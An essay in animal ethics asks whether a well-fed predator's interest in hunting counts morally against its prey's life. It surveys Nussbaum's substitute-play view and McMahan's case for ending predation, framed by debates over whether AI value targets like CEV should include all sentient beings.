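# Does a predator's interest in hunting count against its prey? The question for AI values that include all sentient beings

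## Why the interests of predators and prey conflict

Predators live by killing and eating other animals. Philosophers have long argued about whether the suffering of prey gives humans a reason to intervene, a dispute called the predation problem. They have paid less attention to whether a tiger or a wolf loses anything by not hunting once it has enough to eat, and whether any such loss should be weighed against the life of its prey. These questions also arise in work on artificial intelligence, where some writers want very powerful AI systems to serve the interests of every being that can suffer. Such a system might be able to stop predation, so its designers would need a view on whether it should.

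If a tiger catches a gazelle, the gazelle loses its life, often after a terrifying chase and in great pain. The tiger has several interests at stake. It needs food to stay alive, and in the wild a tiger that keeps missing its prey starves. It may also get something out of hunting itself, including the stalking and the final rush. The continuation of its species is at stake too, though tigers could die out without any living tiger being harmed.

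Different ways of protecting gazelles affect different interests of the tiger. Shooting the tiger takes everything from it. Sterilising all tigers would let the living ones hunt as before, but the species would die out with them. Putting up a fence and bringing the tiger meat stops the hunting but keeps the tiger alive, fed and free to breed, so only this method separates its interest in hunting from its other interests.

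The tiger behind the fence could eat meat from slaughtered cattle, but then cows would be killed instead of gazelles. Cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, would avoid the slaughter, and so might a plant-based feed with added nutrients that cats cannot get from plants. Even if one of these keeps the tiger full and healthy, the fence still stops it from hunting the gazelle grazing on the other side. The tiger loses nothing if tigers hunt only to eat, but if they need or enjoy hunting for its own sake, it loses something that no amount of meat can replace. The *hunting interest* is a predator's interest in hunting itself, apart from its need for food.

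A predator's interest in food and its interest in hunting have to be judged separately because they support very different claims. A starving tiger has about as strong a claim as any animal could have. A well-fed tiger does not need to hunt to avoid starvation, so the argument that tigers "must" hunt to survive does not apply to it. It may still have other needs that hunting meets and food alone does not.

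Some behaviour in the wild suggests that hunger is not the only thing that drives hunting. The Dutch biologist Hans Kruuk, who studied spotted hyenas in Africa and red foxes in England, coined the term "surplus killing" for cases in which predators kill more than they can eat at once and then store or abandon the rest. So having enough meat does not always stop a predator from killing. But this is weak evidence that predators have an interest in hunting, because an animal can do something, as when a moth flies at a lamp, that it would be no worse off for not doing.

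### What it means to count every sentient being

Here, a being has an *interest* in something if its life goes better when it gets that thing and worse when it does not. The being need not understand the interest or be able to ask for it. A being is *sentient* if it can have experiences that feel good or bad, and *sentientism* is the view that every sentient being's interests count morally, whatever its species.

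Sentientism concerns individuals. A species feels nothing, so on this view the continuation of tigers matters only through particular animals, namely those that would mate and rear cubs and those that would later be born. Sentientism rules out discounting an interest because of whose it is, but not because of what it is an interest in. A sentientist might hold that an interest in hurting others counts for nothing, whether it belongs to a tiger or a human. Sentientism therefore gives moral consideration to both the tiger and the gazelle without settling whose interests should prevail.

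An AI system's *value target* is the set of values or wishes that its designers want it to serve. One much-discussed target is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under CEV, a very advanced system would do what humans would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought longer. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, specifies that people would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments and have better self-control, and that the AI would act to the extent that most existing humans would then want the same things. Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), objects that CEV starts from the wishes of humans alone, so an animal's interests count only as far as idealised humans turn out to care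 about them. He compares this to a version that consulted only men and hoped they would be fair to women. Designers cannot leave the choice of whom to consult to the AI, because the procedure needs somebody's wishes to start from. Moret's alternative, sentientist coherent extrapolated volition (SCEV), extrapolates the wishes of all sentient beings, including future ones as they come into existence. SCEV therefore includes both the tiger and the gazelle, whose interests conflict.

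Any value target that gives weight to both animals raises this difficulty, even if no one builds SCEV. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (2026), Michael Dickens recalls that he once expected something like CEV to solve the alignment problem, and expected extrapolated human values to take wild animal suffering seriously. He is now less sure, because work on aligning AI has taken other routes. A system that could protect the gazelle but leaves the tiger to hunt does not avoid the difficulty, because it has let the tiger's interests prevail, or has at least ranked some principle of non-interference above the gazelle's life.

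### The predation problem

People have long wished for a world without predation. Jeff McMahan's *The Meat Eaters* (2010) cites the prophet Isaiah, who in the eighth century BCE imagined the wolf living with the lamb and the leopard lying down with the kid. Isaiah's predators seem to have changed their desires along with their diet, so the question of what they lose by not hunting doesn't arise. The modern argument is about real wolves, which still want to hunt.

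The English reformer Henry Salt modelled his account of rights in *Animals' Rights* (1892) on the philosopher Herbert Spencer's formula that each man is free to do as he wills, provided he does not infringe the equal liberty of any other man. Salt extended this freedom to animals. He argued that they have individuality and character, and that any being with these qualities has a right to exercise them as far as circumstances permit. In his view, animals' rights consist in a "restricted freedom" to live a natural life, within limits set by the permanent needs and interests of the community.

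Salt was thinking of overworked cab horses, cattle markets and vivisection, and the formula works well enough for those cases. But it fails when applied to a tiger and a gazelle. A tiger's natural life includes hunting, which surely exercises its characteristic powers, yet every successful hunt permanently ends another animal's liberty, which Spencer's proviso rules out. Salt did address the objection that "nature is one with rapine". He answered that competition is not the only law governing human society and that scientists were changing their views on animals too. That is a fair reply to people who use nature's cruelty to excuse human cruelty, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between tigers and their prey.

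In *Natural Rights* (1895), the Scottish philosopher D. G. Ritchie argued that the idea of animal rights leads to absurd duties. If animals had rights, humans as their guardians would have to protect the weak ones from the strong. They would have to execute blackbirds and thrushes for eating worms or, if that seemed inhumane, lock the birds up for life on a vegetarian diet and let them slowly starve. They would also have to keep the cat in at night to protect the mice. Since nobody accepts such duties, Ritchie concluded that animals have no rights. He recognized that policing would hurt the predator, but the hurt he described was starvation. He did not consider the different problem posed by a caged thrush that thrived on its new diet.

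Salt (1900), in *The Rights of Animals*, answered Ritchie by appealing to the kinship of humans and animals and to a version of the golden rule, that we should treat an animal as we would willingly be treated if we were that animal. This is good advice for a carter with a horse, but it gives conflicting answers about the fence, because anyone who imagines being the gazelle wants it up, while anyone who imagines being the tiger may well want it down.

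The problem came up again in *Food for Thought* (1973), an exchange of letters between David Rosinger and the philosopher Peter Singer in the *New York Review of Books*. Rosinger had read Singer's essay "Animal Liberation" and asked whether humans have a duty to stop lions from slaughtering gazelles. Singer replied that lions have no obligations, because they cannot look at their conduct from a moral point of view. But if the suffering and death of animals is bad, humans may have a reason to prevent it even when they did not cause it. In practice he would leave wildlife alone, because past attempts to reshape nature led him to think that interference was more likely to add to animal suffering than to reduce it. He thought it would be right to interfere, though, if people could be reasonably certain that a particular intervention would greatly reduce killing and suffering in the long run.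 He added that this followed from his general moral outlook and not from animal liberation as such. Someone who believed in natural rights could reject speciesism, the discounting of interests because of species, and still deny that humans may impose their designs on other animals.

Stephen Clark's paper "The Rights of Wild Things" (1979) turned these scattered remarks into an established topic in animal ethics. Clark returned to Ritchie's objection that animal rights would imply an absurd duty to police predators, and offered several possible replies. The duty might not follow from animal rights at all. It might follow in theory but not apply in practice, because caribou without wolves would multiply, overgraze and starve, and very few people can devote their lives to defending mice. Or the duty might follow and not be absurd.

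Later writers mostly developed one of these. Tom Regan, in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), took the first, arguing that a wolf is not a moral agent, so it cannot violate a sheep's rights, and humans have no duty of justice to defend the sheep against it. Steve Sapontzis, in *Predation* (1984), thought the wolf's innocence was irrelevant. He argued that parents stop a small child from tormenting the cat even though the child is not to blame, and for the same reason they should stop the cat from killing birds. He limited this duty to cases where stopping predation would prevent more suffering than it causes.

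These authors argue mainly about what humans owe to prey, and they say little or nothing about what the predator loses. Singer remarked in a parenthesis that the way to keep lions from killing gazelles would presumably be to eliminate lions, perhaps by sterilisation, but he didn't mention what a lion would lose. He came closest to discussing the interest in hunting when he wrote about pets. He thought it possible to raise healthy dogs and cats on a special vegetarian diet, but the difficulty of altering the "inclinations" of these natural carnivores put him off keeping one. The inclination he meant was eating meat rather than hunting. A later exchange between Singer and Michael Raynor, a reader in Ontario, was also about diet. Raynor mocked the ethical case for vegetarianism by suggesting that campaigners get zoo lions to eat Meow Mix. The economist Tyler Cowen went further in 2003 and proposed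 counting a policy's bad effects on carnivores in its favour, because fewer carnivores means fewer victims.

The neglect has an innocent explanation. As long as stopping a predator meant starving it or wiping out its kind, the harm to it was plain and nobody needed to describe it in more detail. That changes once someone can feed a tiger without harming another animal. If a well-fed tiger suffers because it cannot hunt, then under Sapontzis's limit that suffering counts among the harms of stopping it, and somebody has to judge how large it is.

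### Three questions and four answers

The case of the fed tiger raises three questions. Does the tiger have an interest in hunting, so that its life goes worse without hunting even when it has all the food it needs? If so, does that interest count morally, given that satisfying it normally means killing another animal? And if it counts, how much does it weigh against a gazelle's pain and death?

Three questions call for different kinds of evidence: whether predators have an interest in hunting, whether that interest counts morally, and how much weight it has. People who study animal behaviour can help answer the first, for instance by observing well-fed predators in captivity. Observation can't answer the second, since a person can be certain that a bully enjoys bullying and still wonder whether that enjoyment is any reason to let him continue. The third depends partly on how strong the interests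 are and how many animals are involved, and partly on the rule for combining these facts, and reasonable people disagree about that rule.

The questions also matter separately, even when they lead to the same decision about the fence. One person keeps the fence up because she thinks the tiger loses nothing. Another keeps it up because she thinks the tiger loses a good deal but the gazelle would lose more without the fence. Only the second person still owes the tiger something, so she has a reason to look for another way to give it what it lacks.

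Four positions dominate the discussion. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum would satisfy the predator's drive to hunt with a substitute, as when a zoo gives its tiger a large ball instead of a live gazelle. McMahan holds that prey's suffering is a reason to end predation, if humans can do so without causing greater harm. The political theorist David Schlosberg and others would leave the predator's nature alone because they see eating and being eaten as part of how animals flourish. Moret would have an AI ask what predators and prey would want if they could reflect on it.

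A fair comparison of these positions requires two assumptions. The first is that the animals are sentient, which is hardly controversial for tigers and gazelles, though it would be for the worms in Ritchie's example. The second is that a human or AI could intervene without causing ecological collapse. This is a large assumption, and it sets aside the practical objection that both Singer and Clark relied on. But that objection rests on ignorance and clumsiness, and better tools, such as wildlife contraception and radio tracking, have already weakened it in some cases. It also keeps the present question from arising at all. If every intervention ended in famine, the gazelles would be worse off too, and nobody would need to know what hunting is worth to a tiger.

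## Nussbaum: satisfy the drive without a victim

Nussbaum accepts that a tiger may suffer if it cannot hunt, but she doubts that a live gazelle is needed to relieve this suffering. Her best-known statement of the argument is in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), a book about three groups she thought existing theories of justice had failed: people with disabilities, people in other countries, and animals.

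Her own theory, the *capabilities approach*, judges a society by what each individual is able to do and to be. She developed it with the economist Amartya Sen. A *capability* is a real opportunity to do or be something that belongs to a flourishing life, such as staying healthy, moving about freely or playing. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities for humans, and she holds that justice requires everyone to reach a threshold level of each. Plenty of one does not make up for too little of another. In an earlier essay, *Beyond Compassion and Humanity*, she imagines a government that takes away a citizen's free speech for an hour every Tuesday and doubles her health care in return. She thinks anyone who finds this a fair trade has misunderstood what a basic entitlement is.

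Nussbaum (2006), in *The Moral Status of Animals*, an essay drawn from *Frontiers*, extends the capabilities approach to every sentient animal, arguing that each should have the chance to flourish as the kind of creature it is. A horse needs space and company, and people who kept one comfortable but motionless would wrong it, even if it had never known another life and did not miss one. She disagrees here with utilitarians, who count only pleasure and pain or satisfied and thwarted preferences, and so cannot account for a deprivation the animal never notices.

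Like sentientism, Nussbaum's approach is about individuals, not species, so the extinction of tigers would be unjust only because of what it did to particular tigers. The same goes for prey. If predators keep a herd of gazelles from overgrazing, the survivors may benefit, but the ones they kill do not.

Nussbaum also denies that an animal's nature alone determines what is good for it. The usual life of its species shows roughly what a creature needs, but we still have to judge which of its capacities deserve protection. She leaves the human capacities for cruelty and self-destruction off her list of human capabilities to protect. Most of what she leaves off involves harm to others, and she is strongly inclined to treat the harmful capabilities of animals in the same way. It would seem to follow that a tiger's capacity to hunt doesn't deserve protection.

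### Two descriptions of one hunt

She doesn't think it does, because a lion that can't exercise its predatory capacity appears to suffer greatly, and she finds it hard to call such a life flourishing. The lion is frustrated because it has a drive to hunt and cannot act on it. People can learn to live well without killing one another, but we can't expect a lion to do the same.

Nussbaum resolves this by describing the same behaviour in two ways. A tiger that kills a small animal is also exercising its predatory nature and so avoiding frustration. Nussbaum argues that the capability to kill small animals has no intrinsic ethical value, so political principles can omit it and sometimes even inhibit it. The capability to exercise one's predatory nature may well have value, if the pain of frustration is considerable. The tiger might be able to exercise that nature through a *substitute*, an activity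 or object that engages the drive without a living victim. A keeper who provides one could then prevent the killing without depriving the tiger of anything that has value.

According to Nussbaum, zoos noticed that their predators had too little chance to exercise their predatory capacities, and had to decide whether to give a tiger "a tender gazelle to crunch on". The Bronx Zoo found that it could instead offer a large ball on a rope, whose weight and resistance stand in for the gazelle's. "The tiger seems satisfied," she reports, and she concludes that such solutions seem the most ethically sound wherever predators live under direct human control. She offers no other evidence that the ball works, and whether it does is a question for people who study captive animals.

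Nussbaum's argument also applies outside zoos. Elizabeth Cripps notes in *Saving the Polar Bear, Saving the World* (2010) that *Frontiers* compares the ball to the paper on a string that people use to distract their cats from mice and birds. Cripps also notes that Nussbaum was willing in principle to protect wild gazelles from tigers, if this did individual animals more good than harm.

### Cats, dogs and children

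Nussbaum returned to the subject in "A Peopled Wilderness", an essay published in The New York Review of Books in December 2022, shortly before her book *Justice for Animals* (2023). This time she starts with cats and dogs, whose owners usually discourage them from hunting and, she thinks, treat them rather like children. Parents steer an aggressive child towards competitive sports, and owners steer a cat towards a toy or a scratching post, so the drive has an outlet that harms no one.

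The comparison shows that redirecting a drive need not degrade the creature that has it, since nobody thinks football degrades a child who might otherwise have been fighting. But a child can grow up to understand why fighting is wrong and be glad that somebody stopped him. A cat never will, so its guardian can judge the substitute only by the cat's behaviour. The comparison fits a tiger even less well, since Nussbaum herself says that wild predators have not evolved to be educable in the way that dogs and cats have.

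Nussbaum prefers the more general description because, in a world of many species, everyone has to inhibit some behaviour so that all can live together. She would therefore say that what matters to a cat is exercising its predatory capacities and avoiding frustration, unless overwhelming evidence shows that this doesn't work and that cats without birds to kill are "depressed and miserable". She says the evidence doesn't show this, but cites no study in the essay.

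This test is sensible but weak. A cat might be livelier and more contented when it has birds to hunt, and so lose something real when its owner keeps it in, without coming close to misery. If the cat passes the test, its owner knows that the toy has prevented misery, but not that it has replaced everything the birds provided.

The test may miss the satisfaction of a successful hunt. When the philosophers Bendik-Keymer and Nussbaum discussed the book at a public event, an audience member suggested that hunting species may find powerful fulfilment in a successful hunt, and asked whether justice requires giving them the opportunity. Nussbaum replied that prey do not exist to be eaten, and that good owners give cats a substitute. She did not say whether the fulfilment counts. Her second description of hunting mentions only the pain of not being able to hunt, which is surprising because she criticises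 utilitarians for caring too much about pain. She could answer that the thrill of a kill is a bad pleasure. *Beyond Compassion and Humanity* raises that possibility for some pleasures that animals take in harming others. But this answer would not cover the pleasure of stalking and chasing, which does not require a death.

### What the tiger eats

A ball gives the tiger exercise but doesn't feed it, so a complete substitute has to replace the meat as well as the hunt. Nussbaum did not discuss replacing the meat in the 2006 essay. In The New York Review of Books, she quotes the San Diego Zoo, which feeds its leopards mostly ground meat, with an occasional large bone, thawed rabbit or sheep carcass. The staff sometimes roll some of the food into meatballs and hide them around the habitat to keep the leopards' skills sharp. She objects that this merely moves the torture from the hunt to a factory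 farm that visitors do not see. Meat from a humanely killed animal would be an improvement, because predators usually kill painfully, and lab-grown or plant-based meat would be far better.

Cripps is less comfortable with feeding the tiger a vegetarian diet. Captivity has already damaged the tiger's chance of a flourishing life, so its keepers owe it amends, and she finds plant protein a decidedly unsatisfactory way to make them. But if the tiger enjoys the new food and thrives on it, it is hard to see how the diet wrongs it, and its interest in hunting is a separate matter from what it eats.

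Nussbaum sometimes conflates a predator's need for food with its need to hunt. She describes a bird sanctuary outside Wellington, New Zealand, where a high net keeps cats and rodents away from native birds that never evolved to escape them. It is a real version of the fence between the tiger and the gazelle. She defends it on balance, partly because people can feed the cats outside, though she admits that the cats may kill other small creatures there. Later she says that cats which find food without killing birds are engaging in substitute behaviour. But her argument about the Bronx tiger implies that a well-fed cat still needs something to chase.

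### Wild predators

The method is hard to use outside zoos and homes. A keeper can give one tiger a ball, but nobody can do the same across a large reserve without putting each animal or group in its own enclosure, which Nussbaum says would turn reserves into zoos of "the bad old sort". She also expects that large-scale interference with predation would cause large-scale disaster.

McMahan had suggested that humans might eventually engineer predation out of existence, which would avoid the need for enclosures. Nussbaum rejects this because prey would multiply out of control, and because it shows no respect for the predators, which are not to blame for what they do. The first objection is practical and would no longer apply if somebody found a safe method. The second is harder to assess. Sapontzis had already pointed out that parents may stop a small child from doing harm even though the child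 is not to blame. Sterilised tigers could also still hunt, and Nussbaum holds that a species cannot suffer injustice, so she has to say which individual tiger sterilisation would wrong.

Nussbaum could say that letting tigers die out through birth control wrongs the last of them, which lose the chance to rear young and eventually to live among their own kind. In her reply to letters about the essay from Perry Link and the biologist Adam Wilkins, she does say that a species' survival is typically necessary for its members to flourish. The last tigers' loss would be real, but it has nothing to do with hunting. She also can't treat it as a reason to reject all birth control, because in the conversation with Bendik-Keymer she accepts contraception for elk that have outgrown their habitat. Her objection must be to leaving no tigers at all, and that objection would be just as strong if tigers were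 herbivores.

Nussbaum rejects McMahan's remedy, but this does not make her more tolerant of predation. Some followers of Aristotle hold that a gazelle's natural purpose, or *telos*, is to feed tigers. Nussbaum calls this "bogus Aristotelianism" because the gazelle's goal is to live its own life. She makes an exception only for prey that cannot feel. She thinks insects are not sentient, so under her theory the animals that eat them do no harm.

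Where Nussbaum draws the line on sentience also affects which predators have claims. Daniel Engster (2025), in *Nussbaum's Book of Wonders*, notes that *Justice for Animals* classes sharks and stingrays as non-sentient but nearly all other fish as sentient. On this view a shark has no claim to a substitute for hunting, although the fish it eats can be harmed. Engster questions the line because sharks and spiders plainly strive for things. If striving were enough, many more predators would have a claim to hunt, and many more of the animals they kill would count as victims.

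### From "seems satisfied" to "no real idea"

Between 2006 and 2022 Nussbaum became much less sure that substitutes work. She mentions the weighted ball again in the later essay, but only as something zoos may try, and she no longer reports that the tiger seems satisfied. Wilkins had complained that she treated predators as "bad guys" in need of rehabilitation. She denies this in her answer to Link and Wilkins, and concedes that we have "no real idea" how far a substitute might truly satisfy the instincts of a wild tiger or eagle.

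The difference is partly that she had moved from zoo animals to wild ones. But captive and wild tigers have much the same instincts. If nobody knows how far a substitute would satisfy a wild tiger, the apparent contentment of a single captive tiger is weak evidence that the substitute satisfies it. She had also warned in 2006 that humans know rather little about what a good life is for each kind of animal, so her later concession mostly applies that warning to her own example.

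The principle did not change. Nussbaum thinks humans should consider trying ways of avoiding the harm if any turn up, but until then should do nothing, or nothing much. The main step she recommends is ending what she calls "sado-tourism", in which reserves make money by showing visitors a kill. On her safari in Botswana, tourists left camp at four in the morning to watch wild dogs tear an antelope apart.

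Her restraint therefore depends on ignorance, and critics of *Justice for Animals* have considered what she would do with better knowledge. Clare Coffey's hostile review in The New Atlantis, *Nature, Toothless and Declawed* (2023), describes the result as "predator domestication", with tigers eating laboratory-grown meat and learning new habits as house cats do. Nussbaum can't easily avoid this by treating wild animals as foreigners whose affairs are their own. In *Justice, Democracy and the Political Turn in Animal Ethics* (2025), Alasdair Cochrane complained that her book left it unclear whether wild animals belong to our political communities. Nussbaum insists in her *Response to Alasdair Cochrane* (2025) that she had already counted them as equal citizens whose interests should carry weight in public decisions, which would give the tiger and the gazelle claims on the same government.

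What the tiger can expect depends on its *unmet hunting interest*, which is whatever remains of a predator's interest in hunting after it has the best available substitute. In 2006 Nussbaum wrote as if the ball reduced this interest to nearly nothing. Her later position is that nobody knows how large it is, at least for wild predators.

### Mandle's dilemma

In *Nussbaum on the Animals*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Jon Mandle (2006) asked what it would prove if the ball worked perfectly. Nussbaum's theory is supposed to rest on the dignity of each form of life. If the real problem is the pain of frustration, and the ball is a good solution because the tiger seems content with it, then dignity appears to play no part in the argument. If dignity does matter, how can anyone tell whether a ball on a rope is a worthy substitute or an insult?

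Mandle offered this as a question rather than a refutation, but it is a serious one. A daily pill might remove a tiger's urge to hunt and leave it dozing happily in the sun. If avoiding frustration is all that matters, such a pill would be as good as the ball, and cheaper. Nussbaum can hardly accept that, because she says a comfortable but motionless horse is living a distorted life. But if she says a tiger should be active in its own characteristic way, a critic can answer that this means hunting animals, not balls. Schlosberg makes much the same point.

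Her best reply starts from a small change in her wording. In 2006 the valuable capability was to exercise a predatory nature "so as to avoid" the pain of frustration, which makes the exercise a means to comfort. In 2022 it was to exercise predatory capacities *and* avoid the pain. She may have meant nothing by the change, but the second wording suits her theory better. It explains what is wrong with the pill, which removes the pain but leaves the tiger's capacities unused. Dignity then gives the keeper a reason to provide an activity and not merely relieve the pain.

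This also makes the ball much less of an insult. In Nussbaum's theory, a creature lives with dignity when it has the chance to use its important powers. Honour and how things look to spectators have little to do with it. Only the people watching see the ball as a symbol of a gazelle, while the tiger gets something heavy that resists when pulled. If the tiger puts its whole strength into the struggle, it is hard to say that anyone has humiliated it. If it sniffed the ball once and ignored it, the ball would be a failure, but because it gave the tiger nothing to do rather than because it was insulting.

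### How general should the description be?

The reply still needs a way to choose how to describe the tiger's hunting. It could count as killing gazelles, as catching something that runs away, or simply as using its muscles. No substitute is possible if the tiger needs to kill gazelles, but a treadmill would be enough if it only needs to use its muscles. Mandle asked why the capability to kill small animals has no value, since the fact that it has no value for the small animals is not obviously a sufficient reason. One of his commenters, Will Wilkinson, called the procedure "maddeningly arbitrary" and suspected that Nussbaum was projecting her own feelings onto the tiger.

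Biology alone cannot settle the matter. Nussbaum says that a cat inherits a general tendency which it can express in more than one way, and a cat chasing string supports this. But the cat also inherits a readiness to bite and kill what it catches. The animal's contentment is a better guide, though relying on it alone would bring back the problem of the pill. Her argument rules out "killing gazelles" because of what it does to the gazelle. She treats humans in the same way, since nobody has a protected capability for murder, however much he would enjoy it. So the choice is not arbitrary, but it is an ethical judgement about what a tiger may claim and gives no evidence of what the tiger wants.

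A workable rule would be to leave out the victim and otherwise stay as close as possible to what the animal has a drive to do. By this rule, a heavy ball is better than a treadmill, and a ball with hidden food is probably better than a ball alone. The rule also answers part of an objection in *Justice for Animals*, OpenGlobalRights' review of the 2023 book. The reviewer argues that if people may change behaviour typical of a species, the theory can no longer distinguish unacceptable intrusions from changes the animal should simply adapt to, and warns of "paternalism run wild". Under the rule, the gazelle's death is a reason to redirect the tiger, but there is no victim whose protection would justify keeping an elephant in a cramped pen, even if it has got used to the pen. Nussbaum goes further than the rule allows in places. According to the same review, she would keep city cats indoors for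 their own safety, which takes away their freedom to roam for a reason other than protecting a victim.

The rule settles what humans should provide, but it does not show that the tiger loses nothing. Nussbaum's later definition, which Coffey quotes, says that injustice involves the "wrongful thwarting" of a creature's significant striving. This lets her admit more openly that the tiger strives to kill and that the fence thwarts it, and deny only that the thwarting is wrongful. The tiger might then be worse off even though it is not treated unjustly.

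How much worse off the tiger is with a substitute matters a great deal to Nussbaum's theory, because she promises every individual a threshold. Cripps argues that if hunting live prey is central to a tiger's flourishing, the tiger and the gazelle cannot both reach the threshold. Such conflicts are exceptions in human societies but normal between predators and prey. Ozy Brennan, in *The Virtue of Wonder* (2023), likewise finds it unclear how the approach handles the competing capabilities of predators and prey. If a ball is a good enough substitute, the tiger could reach its threshold by playing with it and the gazelle could reach its own by staying alive. If only a kill will do, Nussbaum faces what she elsewhere calls a tragic conflict, in which every option wrongs somebody.

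## McMahan: the suffering of prey is a reason to end predation

Under McMahan's proposal, living tigers could go on hunting, while humans made sure that later generations either were never born or had no wish to hunt. He first made the case in *The Meat Eaters*, a New York Times essay that the National Humanities Center put before an online forum of philosophers and scientists in September 2010. He expanded the essay into a book chapter, *The Moral Problem of Predation* (McMahan 2015), in which he also answered his critics.

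### The argument

His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it.
2. It is just as bad for the victim whoever or whatever causes it.
3. Anyone who can prevent suffering at little cost has a moral reason to do so.
4. Predation causes suffering on a vast scale.
5. So if humans could reduce or end predation at little cost, and without doing more harm than they prevented, they would have a moral reason to do it.

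For the second premise, McMahan borrows Nussbaum's remark in *Frontiers of Justice* that a painful death is as bad for a gazelle when a tiger inflicts it as when a human does. A commenter in the National Humanities Center forum objected that cruelty is wrong because of what it does to the cruel person's character. A tiger is not a moral agent, so on this view its kills have no moral importance. The philosopher Oscar Horta replied that the commenter had confused what is wrong with what is bad. People can think a famine should be stopped without calling it evil. Horta seems to be right, because the premise doesn't depend on the tiger being to blame.

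The fourth premise is a factual claim. *Nature without Suffering* (Bruers, Davis and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that predation kills 55% of land vertebrates. According to McMahan, a kill can take 15 minutes or more. He finds evidence for and against the idea that captured animals' brains release natural painkillers. Some soldiers notice a grave wound only after the fighting has stopped, but some survivors of maulings remember agony and terror. He accepts that the more often prey go numb, the less urgent the problem is.

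McMahan's conclusion is more modest than critics of the essay often assumed. Other considerations can outweigh a moral reason, so a reason to end predation is not necessarily a duty to end it. McMahan also thinks that our reason not to cause suffering is stronger than our reason to prevent it, so giving up factory farming takes priority over doing anything about tigers. McMahan (2010) called the argument "explicitly conditional" in *Comments on: The Meat Eaters*, his closing reply to the forum.

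The condition rules out most action today, because herbivores without predators could multiply and starve. McMahan would limit their numbers through sterilisation or genetic change. A forum commenter answered that evolution would undo this, because any deer with a mutation that restored its fertility would soon have the most descendants. McMahan replied that people skilled enough to remove predators without disaster could probably deal with such mutations too. He admitted that this might be fanciful, but saw no reason to rule it out in advance.

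### What he says about the predator's loss

McMahan says very little about what the predator loses. In the 2015 chapter, he discusses the pleasure predators take in eating, which someone might weigh against the suffering of prey. (Schopenhauer thought the prey's suffering was obviously greater.) McMahan answers that each meal deprives the prey of a great many meals of its own, and that he knows of no reason to think carnivores enjoy their food more than herbivores do. He also mentions that lions may go hungry when a herd of buffalo drives them off, but he never asks whether a well-fed predator would suffer if it could not hunt. He does say that people who cull deer "enjoy both the killing and the eating of their prey", but he recommends sterilising the deer instead and does not count the hunters' lost enjoyment against this proposal.

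Still, McMahan's premises imply that if a tiger behind a fence suffers from frustration, that suffering counts among the harms of stopping it from hunting, as it does under Sapontzis's limit. Lost pleasure would count for less, because McMahan holds that our reason to prevent suffering is generally stronger than our reason to provide further benefits. A tiger that paced its enclosure in misery would therefore have a serious claim, stronger than that of a contented tiger that never felt the excitement of a chase.

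His point about meals can also apply to hunting. A successful hunt gives the tiger a few minutes of excitement and deprives the gazelle of every later pleasure of its life. But the point doesn't apply to a failed hunt, where the tiger still gets a chase and the gazelle suffers only a fright and some lost energy.

In the National Humanities Center forum, the legal philosopher Victor Tadros pointed out that the harm predators do is a reason to stop them killing, which is different from a reason to stop them existing. It would be enough to make them more like vultures, which live on animals that are already dead. McMahan thought this a good summary of his argument and corrected only a detail. If Tadros is right, a fence and a good substitute would prevent the harm as well as extinction would, and anyone who favors a more drastic method has to argue that it is more practical or kinder to the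 predators.

### Two ways to end predation

McMahan describes two ways to end predation. One is to bring about the gradual extinction of carnivorous species, preferably through sterilisation. In the 2010 essay he imagines a chemical in the animals' food that makes them sterile but lengthens their lives, so that the species dies out without harm to any living member. The other, which he says is not yet technically possible, is to make heritable genetic changes in carnivores so that their descendants gradually become herbivores.

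Unlike a fence, both methods leave existing predators free to hunt. A tiger that is never conceived has no drive to frustrate, and a descendant born without the drive would not miss hunting. McMahan therefore avoids most of the harm that a blocked hunter would suffer, and he doesn't have to weigh a living tiger's frustration against a gazelle's death. The drawback is that existing predators go on killing prey until they die.

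The genetic method avoids frustrating predators only if it removes their drive to hunt along with their need for meat. A tiger with a cow's stomach and a tiger's instincts could live on grass, but it would still want to chase passing animals. McMahan's replies in the forum mention altering both digestion and behaviour. Bruers and colleagues say more explicitly that they want descendants that "neither need nor want to kill". They would change the animals' preferences together with their teeth, jaws and guts, a little in each generation. They note that evolution has already produced plant-eaters from meat-eating ancestors, including the giant panda. This shows that the change is possible, but not that the appetite for meat and the drive to hunt would fade at the same rate. Some generations might still have the urge to hunt after their bodies were no longer suited to it.

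For the transition, Bruers and colleagues suggest robots that move like prey and dispense cultured meat when a predator catches them. The robots would spare prey sooner and let predators keep using their instincts. But they would need constant repair and restocking over huge areas, so Bruers and colleagues treat them as a stopgap. The genetic method might therefore depend for generations on the kind of substitute Nussbaum wants, and on how well it works.

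### What living predators would still lose

Sterilisation deprives living predators of offspring. In *Painlessly Killing Predators*, the philosopher Ben Bramble claims that it would cause many of them unbearable pain, first from being unable to reproduce and then from watching their species die out. He offers no evidence for either claim. A tigress may miss having cubs, but the second claim is hard to believe because she can't know that tigers are disappearing everywhere.

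She could notice a lack of company, though this would matter more to a wolf. The philosopher Lori Gruen argued in the National Humanities Center forum that social animals need others of their kind to live well and to learn how their species behaves, and that extinction destroys a community's whole way of living, even a predatory one. McMahan replied that this shows only that a species, if it exists at all, should have enough members for them all to live decently. But a species that is dying out must at some point have too few. The last wolves would have no young to raise and fewer partners to hunt with, so sterilisation could spoil their hunting even if no one forbade it. Keepers could reduce this harm by bringing the survivors together.

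The genetic method lets predators have young, but Bramble thinks they would lose the chance to teach their offspring to hunt or share a kill with them. He suggests that the damaged relationship might leave the predators confused or depressed. If so, a predator has an interest in teaching its young to hunt as well as in hunting. Bramble admits that science hasn't confirmed this and that it is probably true only of the more intelligent predators. The loss would be small if the change were slow enough, since each mother would raise cubs only slightly less predatory than herself.

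### The predators that are never born

Extinction also means no more good tiger lives. In the forum, the philosopher Paula Casal defended carnivores by arguing that hunting requires intelligence, memory, planning and cooperation, and that carnivores tend to have long, interesting lives. On her account, hunting may be part of what makes a predator's life worth living. McMahan took her to be defending the value of species, and questioned how much weight that value has against suffering. He did not answer her point about the lives of individual carnivores.

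McMahan could have answered that a tiger that is never conceived is not a victim. If the good lives such tigers would have had count anyway, the lives of the animals that would replace them must count too. In BLTC's *Reprogramming Predators* (2009, last updated in 2015), the philosopher David Pearce argues that keeping lions uses resources that could support other animals. He estimates that roughly a tenth of an organism's energy passes to its predator, so one lion takes the place of a good deal of herbivore life.

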